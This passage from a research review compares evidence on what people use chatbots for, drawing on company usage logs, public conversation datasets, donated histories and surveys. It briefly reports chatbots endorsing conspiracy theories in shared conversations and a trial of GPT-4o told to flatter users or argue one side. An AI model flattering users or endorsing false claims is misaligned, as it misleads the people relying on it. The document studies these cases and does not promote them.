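The original system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy so that staff can move from a broad subject to a narrow one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) questions how well these steps protect users, and gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

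The main advantage of clustering over OpenAI's method is that it can find uses nobody thought to list. But the result depends on how the model first describes each conversation. For the nephew whose uncle doubts the moon landing, it might write "asks whether the moon landing was faked" or "wants help replying to a relative". The conversation would probably be grouped with questions about history under the first description, and with family messages under the second.

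The minimum group size can also hide rare subjects. Suppose the minimum is 50 and a sample contains 400 conversations about conspiracy theories. If Clio puts them all in one group, it keeps the group. If it divides them by theory into ten groups of 40, it removes all ten. The topic could therefore appear in one report and be missing from the next even if people asked the same things.

### Where politics and rumours end up

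OpenAI built its categories to show what people want ChatGPT to do, and it instructs its classifier to pick the capability the user is interested in. A message's subject affects its category only when it coincides with a task, as with recipes. Political messages therefore fall into several categories. In OpenAI's own examples, a question about current conflicts in the Middle East is classed as specific information, a request for an argument about the importance of the national debt as arguments and summaries, and a question about the causes of the French Revolution as tutoring.

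Under the definitions, a screenshot of a viral post with the question "is this real?" would probably count as analysing an image. A user who asks whether ChatGPT has orders to hide the truth is asking about the model. Someone whose brother has fallen for a conspiracy theory and stopped speaking to the family is discussing relationships. Questions about politics, rumours and conspiracies can therefore turn up in every group except perhaps Technical Help, so the 21.3% for Seeking Information isn't an upper limit on fact-checking.

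The closest thing to a subject list in OpenAI's data is its classification of messages by work activity. The classifier sorts messages, whether or not they are for work, into 332 activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. These include "Monitor external affairs, trends, or events" and "Research historical or social issues", for which OpenAI gives the example "french revolution causes". The first release gives monthly shares for US messages, with rare activities merged into one line. Researchers could use these two activities as rough stand-ins for political and historical questions, though the categories don't distinguish a student's homework from a conspiracy theorist's research. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) extended the data to 165 activities in nearly 100 countries.

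The random noise OpenAI adds to its counts to protect privacy is too small to explain why fact-checking isn't reported separately. The noise is meant to stop anyone from inferring anything about a single message, and the formula in OpenAI's notes to the first release implies a standard deviation of at most about 25 messages in a month's 100,000. If 1% of messages were fact-checks, there would be about 1,000 of them, and noise and sampling error together would rarely shift the count by more than 80. Classifying the messages accurately would be the harder problem, because false positives inflate the count of any rare use.

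Anthropic's list of outputs doesn't separate fact-checking from other explanations either. If Claude tells a user that a rumour is false, the output would most likely count as an explanation, as would an account of how photosynthesis works.

### Election-related use

Anthropic said elections accounted for less than 0.5% of use across its products in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. Another Anthropic page puts the share of Claude.ai conversations that touched on elections at less than 1%. The two figures are compatible because the first also counts traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software, which presumably has little to do with voting. A small proportion of the election conversations broke Anthropic's rules, mostly the ones on political campaigning.

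*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis of Claude usage data, looked at politics more broadly and found it in about half a percent of US conversations. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. In states with primary elections in May, the share rose by about 20%, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

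These figures can't show whether political use has grown since 2024, because one set covers elections worldwide and the other covers politics in the United States. Both come from a chatbot whose users do an unusual amount of programming. OpenAI's topic files have no category for politics or elections, so there is no comparable share for ChatGPT, which has far more users.

### Who can check the results

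In each of these studies, a company used its own model to classify the use of its own product and released only totals, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's objection that outsiders can't re-analyse the data applies to all of them. The companies also have a stake in the results. OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 study said that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", which is easier to argue if people use it for tutoring and recipes than for some other purposes. None of this suggests that the totals are false. The greater risk is that companies leave some questions out, since a company has little reason to count how often people discuss conspiracy theories with its chatbot.

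The argument for using the companies' logs anyway is that nobody else has a representative sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella themselves found that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times compared with a broader sample. OpenAI also publishes its classifier's full instructions, so outsiders can see exactly how it would label a given message, and some have applied its 24 topics to other collections. They still can't tell how often it labels real messages wrongly.

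In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that analyses by AI labs often answer the lab's own questions. As a compromise, it let three outside research groups design their own studies, collected the data for them and left the analysis to them. The groups could choose their questions, but they still depended on Anthropic's tool to read the conversations. Anthropic also says that public datasets lean towards casual use, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that WildChat leans towards technical users. Both can be right, because Anthropic is comparing the datasets with Claude use, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are comparing WildChat with ordinary ChatGPT users.

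## What released, shared and donated conversations show

Outsiders, or at least independent researchers, can read the conversations in several collections, unlike those in the companies' logs. Journalists and academics have used these collections to make their own lists of what people do with chatbots. The lists differ from OpenAI's and from one another, mostly because each collection includes different people.

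### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat

The first release of WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contained about a million conversations, and a later release has 4.8 million.

In an early count from 2024, Washington Post reporters sorted a random sample of 458 queries. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework help, 17% search and other inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding, with the other 22% in smaller categories. The margin of error on the larger shares is almost four percentage points, so the true order of the top three could easily be different. VICE adds that 7% of the conversations were attempts to get sexual content.

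The Post counted only the first prompt that each user sent each day. According to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, this reduced nearly 200,000 English conversations to nearly 40,000. The rule keeps heavy users from dominating the count, but it leaves out their later prompts that day.

According to the same passage, researchers consider WildChat largely representative of how people use chatbots. OpenAI's logs don't support that for creative writing and role-play, since games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and fiction is only one of five topics within Writing. WildChat identified users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so people may have preferred it for stories they didn't want attached to an account.

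Ma and colleagues applied OpenAI's categories to the 37,845 WildChat conversations that came from Australian internet addresses between April 2023 and July 2025. They classified 74.8% of the conversations as Doing, compared with 39.8% in OpenAI's global data, and 61.1% as work, compared with 37.3%. Writing was the largest group at 33.2%, followed by Seeking Information at 20.2% and Self-Expression at 16.7%.

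Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may have a local style of use, more focused on getting tasks done. The comparison is too loose to show that, because they count academic requests as work, which OpenAI normally doesn't. They also reused OpenAI's instructions without checking the labels by hand, and some of the results look odd. For example, the model classed 81% of Multimedia conversations as work. It also classed 7.6% of the work conversations as developing care or treatment plans, which suggests that it labelled some patients' requests as doctors' work.

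It isn't clear how many of these users were in Australia either. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations and Russian for 4.8%, far more than the share of Australians who speak each language. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Iran or Russia during these years, so some of the conversations may have come from people there who connected through an Australian server. Only 1,288 conversations, or 3.4%, related to Australia. About a quarter of those were about culture and media, such as football or Anzac Day, and 11% were about law and government.

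In WildChat, the share of Self-Expression rose from under 10% in most months of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people broadened their use as they got used to the chatbot. But WildChat's users change over time, so those in June 2025 may not be the same people as in 2023. Self-Expression also includes greetings and chitchat, and conversations of that kind averaged 1.05 exchanges, so nearly all ended after one. A few users or automated scripts sending one-line greetings could have produced much of the rise.

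WildChat's reputation for over-counting programming comes largely from an earlier draft of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study that was circulating by April 2026. They compared WildChat with chat histories from their own donors. Programming made up 34.4% of Indian conversations in WildChat and 7.6% of those from Indian donors. For Brazil, the shares were 17.3% and 2.4%. These comparisons are the source of the claim that programming is four to seven times as common in WildChat. They used the same classifier on both datasets, so differences in labelling can't explain the gap.

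Not every sample seems to over-count coding. Coding was 7% of the Post's English sample, and programming was 6.1% of the Australian one, not far above the 4.2% in OpenAI's logs. Fiction stands out in English-speaking countries. In the same draft, it made up 18.5% of WildChat conversations from the United States and 40.2% of those from the United Kingdom. In Japan, 49.8% of conversations were about images or other media. WildChat's chatbot replied in text, so these were presumably requests for prompts to paste into an image generator.

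Heavy users probably explain some of these extremes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sampled only WildChat users with at least ten conversations. Their Vietnamese sample has 59,186 conversations from 258 users, about 229 each, and 86% of the conversations were classified as Writing. A few people repeatedly making the same kind of request could determine a whole country's figure.

LMSYS-Chat contains a million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 different models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a single web interface, which hosted a demo of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. People often went there to see how good a model was, and the data doesn't show whether someone typed a riddle to trick the chatbot or because they wanted it solved. The conversations average two exchanges, so few are long. LMSYS-Chat's topic shares would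 describe visitors to a testing site and would be a poor estimate for any one product.

### Conversations shared by link

Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses in the formats five chatbots use for shared conversations. This produced 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. A model sorted the user messages into 24 topics.

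| Chatbot | Conversations | Exchanges per conversation | Seeking Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 5.3 | 34.2% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.4 | 63.3% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.7 | 42.8% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.9 | 38.3% |
| Claude | 946 | 4.5 | about 19% |

The figure for Claude, about 19%, is calculated from the other four chatbots' shares and the 39.6% average that Yan and colleagues report for Seeking Information. That must be a simple average of the five chatbots, because the other four shares are too low to produce it if each chatbot counts in proportion to its size. Claude's 946 conversations therefore affected the average as much as ChatGPT's 102,740. Weighted by the number of exchanges, the average would be about 36%.

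The Grok conversations come from private chats on Grok's own website, not from public threads on X. Grok had the highest share of Multimedia, at 4.4%, and Claude had the highest share of Technical Help, at 17.0%. Writing's share was 10% or 11% for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

Yan and colleagues conclude that people choose a chatbot for what they think it does well. This is likely true of Perplexity, a search engine that answers in sentences. For the other chatbots, the differences could also come from what people like to share or from the period covered, since the Grok links begin only in December 2024. The labels are also rough. The model that assigned them matched the human answer on 82 of 100 English test messages, but nearly two fifths of the conversations are in other languages. It also put 19% of messages under Other or Unknown.

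De Vynck and Merrill's 2025 Washington Post study, *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*, used the same archive. It started from 93,268 shared conversations and kept the roughly 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. The ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat also come from the Internet Archive and run to August 2025. The two collections probably overlap a great deal, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

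In more than 10% of the conversations, users mused about abstract subjects such as politics, theoretical physics, the nature of reality or their own ideas for medical breakthroughs. In some of these, the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI's list of topics doesn't include musing, so there is no comparable figure for ChatGPT as a whole.

The Post classed about 10% of the conversations as emotional, including those where people discussed their feelings, asked ChatGPT about its own beliefs or emotions, or addressed it romantically or by a nickname. OpenAI's 1.9% figure covers only relationships and personal reflection, so comparing the two can't show how much more emotional the shared conversations are. De Vynck and Merrill also cite OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. That measure is narrower still, because it counts people with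 a possible problem rather than conversations with emotional content.

People share ordinary conversations as well as striking ones. The 10% for musing is consistent with a preference for the striking, but De Vynck and Merrill also found more factual lookups and practical tasks than OpenAI had reported, and ShareChat's 34.2% for ChatGPT is well above the 21.3% for Seeking Information in OpenAI's logs. It is natural to send a friend a plain answer to a factual question. Shared links seem to lack Writing, perhaps because people send the finished letter and not the conversation that produced it.

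Some of the people in these collections didn't mean to publish anything. In July 2025 OpenAI removed an option that let search engines find shared conversations, because users had made some public by accident. The Post's collection contains more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers, some of them apparently private. One user asked for help with a police report about a husband's threats and included names and an address. Accidental sharing makes the data less skewed toward conversations people wanted others to see, though nobody knows how many were shared this way.

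### Donated histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with conversations dating back as far as December 2022. Using a method from Anthropic, they sorted all 202,590 conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Personal use had the largest share in every country, from 55.0% in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. Across the four countries, work made up 20.8% of conversations and coursework 19.6%.

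These labels are among the more reliable in this field. The model reached a kappa of 0.82 against an author's hand labels for 194 conversations. Its most common error was labelling personal conversations as work, so if anything the personal share is slightly too low. The proportions depend heavily on who donated. In the earlier draft, coursework makes up 24% to 36% of conversations among donors under 26, depending on the country, and 9% to 16% among those over 35.

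When their chats are sorted into OpenAI's 24 topics, the donors look rather like ChatGPT users in general. Practical Guidance makes up 28.8%, Seeking Information 22.0%, Writing 21.5% and Technical Help 8.5%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say the donors ask for technical help less than average, because their draft gives OpenAI's global share as 14%. OpenAI's figure for mid-2025 was about 5%, which puts the donors above average.

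The researchers also looked for topics in each country's conversations without using a preset list. Their method resembles Clio's, but it grouped conversations by the text of their first ten exchanges rather than by a model's descriptions of them. Software divided each country's conversations into 500 small groups, then merged these into about 50, and the researchers reviewed the group names that language models had drafted.

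This revealed uses that OpenAI's list hides. Urdu–English translation was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Advice on making money online made up more than 5% in both India and Pakistan. Emotional self-reflection made up a similar share in Brazil, but was not among the 15 largest groups anywhere else.

Among the Nigerian conversations, the current-affairs group is the most relevant to politics and rumours. Under OpenAI's list, most of it would presumably go into "Specific Info", which accounts for 21% of those conversations and also covers every other kind of factual lookup. In the draft, current affairs makes up between 6% and 7% each of the donors' work, coursework and personal conversations, so some of it must be essays, lessons and articles rather than people following the news.

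The size of a use found in this way depends on how finely the researchers divide it, as their figures for health show.

| How the researchers measured health | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's topic for health, fitness, beauty or self-care | about 4.5% | 7.7% |
| The largest single group, health and wellness | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| All groups whose names suggest health or medicine | 10.1% | 17.3% |

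A missing group is even harder to interpret. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that religion appears only in Nigeria and Pakistan, and their draft gives it 0.0% in India and Brazil. But they also describe a Brazilian who pasted a verse of scripture and asked about a religious role. In Brazil, the software put such conversations in groups with other names. The same could have happened to conspiracy theories or fact-checking in any of the four countries.

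The exported files also record which tools ChatGPT used. According to the draft, it searched the web in 12% to 16% of conversations, depending on the country. In the rest, which included many questions about current events, it answered from its training or from text the donors had pasted in. The share with web searches is low partly because the histories start in 2022, before search was available to all users.

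Roy Chowdhury and Garimella summarise two smaller donation studies from 2026. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam and colleagues collected 825,000 interactions from 300 people, who had obtained their records under European data-protection law. Over time, people's messages became more social in tone, they treated ChatGPT more like a person, and questions about health and mental health increased. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues collected 48,495 conversations from 82 adults in the United States, and found that a larger share of heavier users' conversations were reflective. Participants averaged about 590 conversations each, compared with 162 in the four-country study, so even the light users may have been heavy users by ordinary standards.

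A much larger project began publishing in October 2026. Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI* draws on ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share. Its figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, an average of about one a week each. A model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects based on the user's messages. Health and medicine was the most common, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images.

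The Rutgers subjects, unlike OpenAI's topics, include politics, whose share rises and falls with the news. The hourly figures resemble those in Anthropic's reports. Work's share peaks in mid-morning at about one conversation in nine, and health's share peaks at around 5 or 6 a.m. at about one in eight. Few people are awake at that hour, so the health peak reflects a small number of conversations, probably from people who can't sleep or don't feel well.

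### The rise in expressive conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also labelled their donors' conversations as Asking, Doing or Expressing. Expressing rose from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in every country. New kinds of people joining could cause such a rise without anyone changing their habits, so the researchers compared the first three active months of each of 449 long-standing users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The average share of Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of these users. Asking fell by 10.6 points and Doing by 3.0.

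The same people's conversations therefore did change. The study doesn't settle whether people learned to confide in ChatGPT or ChatGPT became better at drawing them out, but one result favours the second explanation. People who started in 2022 or 2023 and people who started in 2024 had nearly the same share of Expressing at any given date, with an average gap of 2.7 points. If experience were the main cause, the first group should have been well ahead. A new model, by contrast, reaches everyone at about the same time. GPT-4o replaced its predecessor in these histories within about two months of its release in mid-2024.

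The Expressing label is much less accurate than the one for work and coursework. The human coder agreed with only 35% of the model's Expressing labels, and the model found 78% of the conversations that the coder considered Expressing. At those rates, a measured share of 20% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. The 9% is very approximate because the error rates probably come from only about 40 conversations with the label.

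The model's false positives must have increased since 2023 along with the real cases. For two thirds of its Expressing labels to be wrong, it must have marked at least a tenth of ordinary Asking and Doing conversations as Expressing. It can't have done so in 2023, when the label covered only a few percent of all conversations. Much of the 13.7-point rise therefore probably came from conversations that a person would still call a question or a task, but that contained more personal detail than before.

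The conversations themselves support this. One author read 100 randomly chosen Expressing conversations from each country and noted what users disclosed and what they asked for. Few conversations were purely emotional, and nearly all contained a request. A young user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who stopped responding, and wanted to know what to do. In both cases, the chatbot needed the personal story to give a useful answer. The nephew who explains his quarrel with his uncle before asking about the moon landing would fit this pattern.

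Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge limits to the reading. One person read the conversations, without a codebook or a second coder, so the reading can show what forms these conversations take but not how common each form is. The classifier also selected the conversations, so if it often mislabels requests as expression, the sample will contain many requests.

### One study, two answers about delegation

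The April 2026 draft and the September 2026 version use the same 202,590 conversations but differ on one of the main findings. In the draft, people increasingly hand tasks to ChatGPT, and Doing rises from below 20% of conversations in early 2023 to 30–35% by late 2025. In the September version, Doing is roughly flat, except in Nigeria, and the growth is in Expressing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't explain the change, but their two descriptions of the method differ in three ways.

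| | April draft | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
| What the model labelled | Each conversation, once | Each user message, followed by a majority vote |
| Categories | Asking, Doing, Expressing | The same three, with Expressing defined as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, plus Other |

The second change could easily matter most. Suppose someone, in separate messages, asks for a cover letter, mentions leaving their last job because of an awful manager, admits to being nervous about this one, and asks whether the letter sounds desperate. A model that labels the whole conversation would probably label it Doing, since the user mainly wants the letter. If it labeled each message instead, it would mark one as Doing, two as Expressing and one as Asking, and the vote would make the conversation Expressing.

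If people added more remarks of this kind over the years, the vote would move more and more conversations out of Doing, which could hide a real rise in delegated tasks. Both versions could be accurate, because the draft counts conversations that exist to get something done, while the September version counts conversations in which most messages are instructions. But this is a guess. The new model or the new definition of Expressing could also have caused the difference, and only a rerun that changed one thing at a time could identify the cause.

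The draft also says that OpenAI's 2025 study found a similar shift towards Doing, but that study found Doing in decline. The September version dropped both this claim and the finding it was meant to support.

The two versions also describe the topic assignment differently. In the draft, GPT-4o assigned topics from the eleventh message of each longer conversation and the ten before it. In the September version, GPT-5-mini assigned them from the first five exchanges. Yet the shares of the four largest topic groups are identical to the first decimal place. Two models that read different parts of 202,590 conversations wouldn't agree that closely. The September version probably reuses the draft's topic labels, in which case one of the descriptions is wrong. The error wouldn't change the topic shares, but outsiders need to know which method produced them before comparing them with other studies.

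### How the selection biases compare

Each collection has a different entrance, and the entrance decides who and what it over-counts.

| Collection | How a conversation gets in | What it probably over-counts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | The user accepts recording in return for free access | Programming in India and Brazil, fiction in Britain and the United States |
| LMSYS-Chat | The user tries out models on a testing site | Test questions and technical subjects |
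| Shared links | The user creates a link and the Internet Archive saves the page | Musing, factual answers and long conversations |
| Four-country donation | The user exports a whole history for payment | Coursework and ways of earning money online |

People behave differently when they know someone is recording them, and this affects WildChat most, because its users agreed to the recording before they typed anything. Yan and colleagues point out that people who share a link usually decide to do so after the conversation, so the conversation is more natural. But these people choose which conversations to share, and they seem to leave out the ones they would find embarrassing. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat.

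Donors also wrote their messages before they had heard of the study, and they hand over everything they haven't deleted, including dull requests. That makes donation the best of these sources for studying an ordinary week of use, but donors may not be typical users. The four-country study recruited them on Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and 17.7% of the Indian conversations were about subjects related to finance and earning. In the draft, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that recruitment doesn't fully explain this, because the figure was only 3.3% for Nigerians recruited on the same site. The comparison does suggest a real difference between the countries, but it doesn't show that other Indians ask about earning money nearly as often as these donors do.

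Using Clickworker workers as donors also distorts the comparison with WildChat. They are less likely than people in general to hold salaried office jobs, so they may ask about programming less than the average Indian or Brazilian user does. If so, WildChat over-counts programming by less than the estimated four to seven times. The September version leaves out the WildChat comparison.

Pooling the collections wouldn't cancel these biases, because they don't offset each other equally. A combined figure for fiction, for example, would depend mostly on how many WildChat conversations were included. A better test is whether a pattern appears in collections that gathered conversations in different ways. Health does fairly well on this test, because it is a leading subject among Rutgers's American panel and among the donors in India and Brazil. The dominance of work in the Australian data does poorly,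 because it appears neither in OpenAI's logs nor among the donors.

The most useful way to check figures for rare uses is to read the conversations, but outsiders have limited access to the text of donated ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered publishing the text, as WildChat does, but decided against it because several years of someone's messages can identify them even without a name. They have released the label, month, country, age and gender for each conversation, and academics can apply to see part of the text. Anyone can therefore recalculate the 7.0% for current affairs in Nigeria, but to find out how many of those conversations were attempts to check a rumour, a researcher would have to apply for access and read many of them.

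## What people say in surveys about their use

Surveys also reach people who never use a chatbot. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center from February 17 to 23, 2026. They asked whether people ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. They then asked those users whether they used chatbots for each purpose on a list.

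| Purpose, in Pew's words | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 86% | 42% |
| For fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| To create or edit images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| To get medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| To get diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| To get news | 27% | 13% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| For companionship | 8% | 4% |

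Figures for all adults are easy to confuse with figures for chatbot users. ABC News reported that 42% of adults who used chatbots used them to search for information, but that is the share of all adults. The share among users is 86%.

Pew's list of uses does not include politics or checking claims. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true might say yes to searching for information, getting news, both or neither.

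### News, and how much the wording matters

Several organisations have asked Americans about news, and their results range from 7% to over 40%.

In 2025, 2% of adults told Pew Research Center that they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never (*Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). A quarter therefore did so at least rarely, but in February 2026 only 13% said yes to the question in the table above. Chatbot use as a whole was growing fast, so a real fall of that size is unlikely. People who would have picked "rarely" probably say no when the only choices are yes and no.

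Gallup surveyed 2,062 adults from May 4 to 17, 2026, and asked how much they rely on AI tools when getting news and information. 7% said a great deal or a fair amount, 12% said some, and 23% said only a little. The question covers "information" as well as news, and any AI tool rather than only chatbots. Either difference could account for much of the gap with Pew.

The largest survey is the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, which uses a YouGov poll of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is 18% among people who follow the news most closely and 7% among those who look once a day. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

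Press Gazette (2026) notes that the same report found no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), which Pew published on December 7, finds a small rise in the United States since 2025. Both can be right if the growth came later in the year, or among occasional users, since a question about the past week misses most of them. Haner also reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

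The Reuters Institute comes closest to asking about fact-checking. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. That last use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. About a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news, so about 3% of everyone surveyed ask about a source's reliability. But asking whether a source is reliable differs from asking whether a claim is true, and people who only check rumours may not count that as using a chatbot for news.

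### Health, advice and company

Survey answers about health also depend on the wording. Pew found that 20% of adults ever use chatbots for medical advice. HealthDay (2026) reports that a quarter of the more than 5,500 adults Gallup surveyed from October to December 2025 had used AI for physical or mental health information. ABC News cites a finding by KFF, a health research organisation, that 29% use AI for health advice monthly. KFF's figure is higher than Pew's, although monthly users should be a subset of those who ever use it. Presumably "medical advice" sounds more serious than "health advice", so fewer people describe their own questions that way.

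Use of chatbots for emotional support varies most with age. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five adults under 30 use them for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and fewer of those who are older. Only 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The Gallup respondents were younger and mostly not American, and teenagers may be more likely than older adults to call a chatbot a companion. The two surveys don't show how much each of these contributes to the difference.

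### Politics in the United States

Polls about politics are smaller. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in April and found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Up to 44% therefore do, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's results. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 44% use them for politics, about nine in ten users ask about politics, yet only 27% say they use chatbots for news. Verasight's sample probably has a larger share of chatbot users than the population does.

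Change Research polled 1,892 people from May 5 to 10, 2026, recruiting them through online ads and text messages and weighting the sample to match registered voters. Asked how they were likely to learn about candidates, 68% named news articles. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. These were intentions in May, and people may not act on them by November. Voters also seem to distinguish between getting information from a chatbot and using one to choose a candidate. In Verasight's poll, 63% said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for.

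### The British election study

The most thorough study of voters comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters, conducted in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. The researchers recruited respondents online and weighted their answers by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade.

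Two questions in the survey covered the use of chatbots for political information. In the earlier one, respondents chose from a list of sources, such as television and newspapers, those they had used in the past four weeks to find out about UK political issues or current affairs. Television came first at 54%, followed by social media at 36%, and 9% chose AI chatbots. The later question was whether people had consulted a chatbot in the past four weeks on any of several topics, one of which was UK current affairs or political issues, including the election. Of the 1,024 chatbot users, 32% said they had consulted one on that topic, or 13% of the whole sample.

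The 13% figure became the headline. UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports it as around one in eight voters seeking information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". The survey question was broader than that, because a person who asked about the war in Gaza could also have said yes. The abstract places the use in the week before the election, but the questionnaire covers four weeks. The 9% figure is equally fair, but it answers a slightly different question. People asked to name their sources may leave out one they consulted once, while people shown a list of topics may remember it. The respondents had also just answered two questions about political news, so politics was on their minds when they reached the list.

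Among people who had used chatbots for politics and gave an opinion, 89% found the answers useful, 87% found them accurate, and most considered them politically neutral. These are users' impressions, and a person who asks a question usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

To find out whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed, the researchers ran randomised trials with 2,858 other British participants, whom they recruited on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. The first trial had 1,147 people and went as follows:

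1. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. The researchers assigned 584 of them to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and 563 to an ordinary search engine.
3. Each participant researched two of the four topics, chosen at random. The other two served as a comparison.
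4. Participants rated the statements again.

After researching a topic, both groups agreed more with true statements about it and less with false ones. The shifts were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and were similar for all three chatbots. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for the other group.

The trial doesn't establish that chatbots and search are equally effective. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and the chatbot group's gain was 0.02 larger than the search group's, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance that differences within ±0.05 were too small to matter. To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to fit inside that range, but they count it as evidence of equivalence that the interval encloses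 the range. The data are compatible with chatbots being about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective. The best estimate is still that the two are about equally effective, and nothing in the trial suggests that chatbots misinformed people on balance.

The second trial, with 1,711 people, tested GPT-4o under hidden instructions. One version was given the participant's opinions and told to flatter them. Another was told to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither changed belief in true and false statements differently from the ordinary version. This isn't very surprising for the persuasive version, because its instructions allowed only accurate information. The trial therefore provides little evidence about chatbots set up to deceive.

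The answer key also has flaws. It marks as true the claim that "50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables", which is about right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole. It marks as false the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, though some have. A participant whose chatbot explained either point correctly would have lost marks. Both groups were given the same statements, so these errors probably add noise to the comparison more than they bias it.

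Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge other limits: the study covered one country and four topics, sessions were short, and search engines now show AI summaries, so the comparison group may also have seen AI output. Participants were also unusually familiar with chatbots, with 45% using one at least weekly. The study assigned their topics, whereas someone who half believes a relative's claim about the moon landing would choose their own question and might word it to get the answer they wanted.

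### How a third of users can make up one percent of conversations

In one month, 32% of British chatbot users asked about politics, while in Anthropic's data politics makes up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude. Both figures can be true because most people who ask about politics do so rarely and also ask about many other things.

This example divides 1,000 users by how often they use chatbots, in the proportions Gottfried and colleagues found for Pew. The numbers of conversations are assumptions.

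| How often they use a chatbot | Users | Conversations each in four weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 80 | 280 | 22,400 |
| Several times a day | 250 | 84 | 21,000 |
| About once a day | 160 | 28 | 4,480 |
| Several times a week | 200 | 16 | 3,200 |
| Less often | 310 | 2 | 620 |
| All | 1,000 | 52 on average | 51,700 |

Now suppose that 320 of them, or 32%, each have two conversations about politics in those four weeks. That makes 640 conversations, or 1.2% of the total. With one each, the share is 0.6%. In general,

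share of conversations = share of users who ask × political conversations per asker ÷ average conversations per user

For politics to reach 10% of conversations, each of the 320 would need to have about 16 political conversations in four weeks, or one every other day, and few people are that interested in politics.

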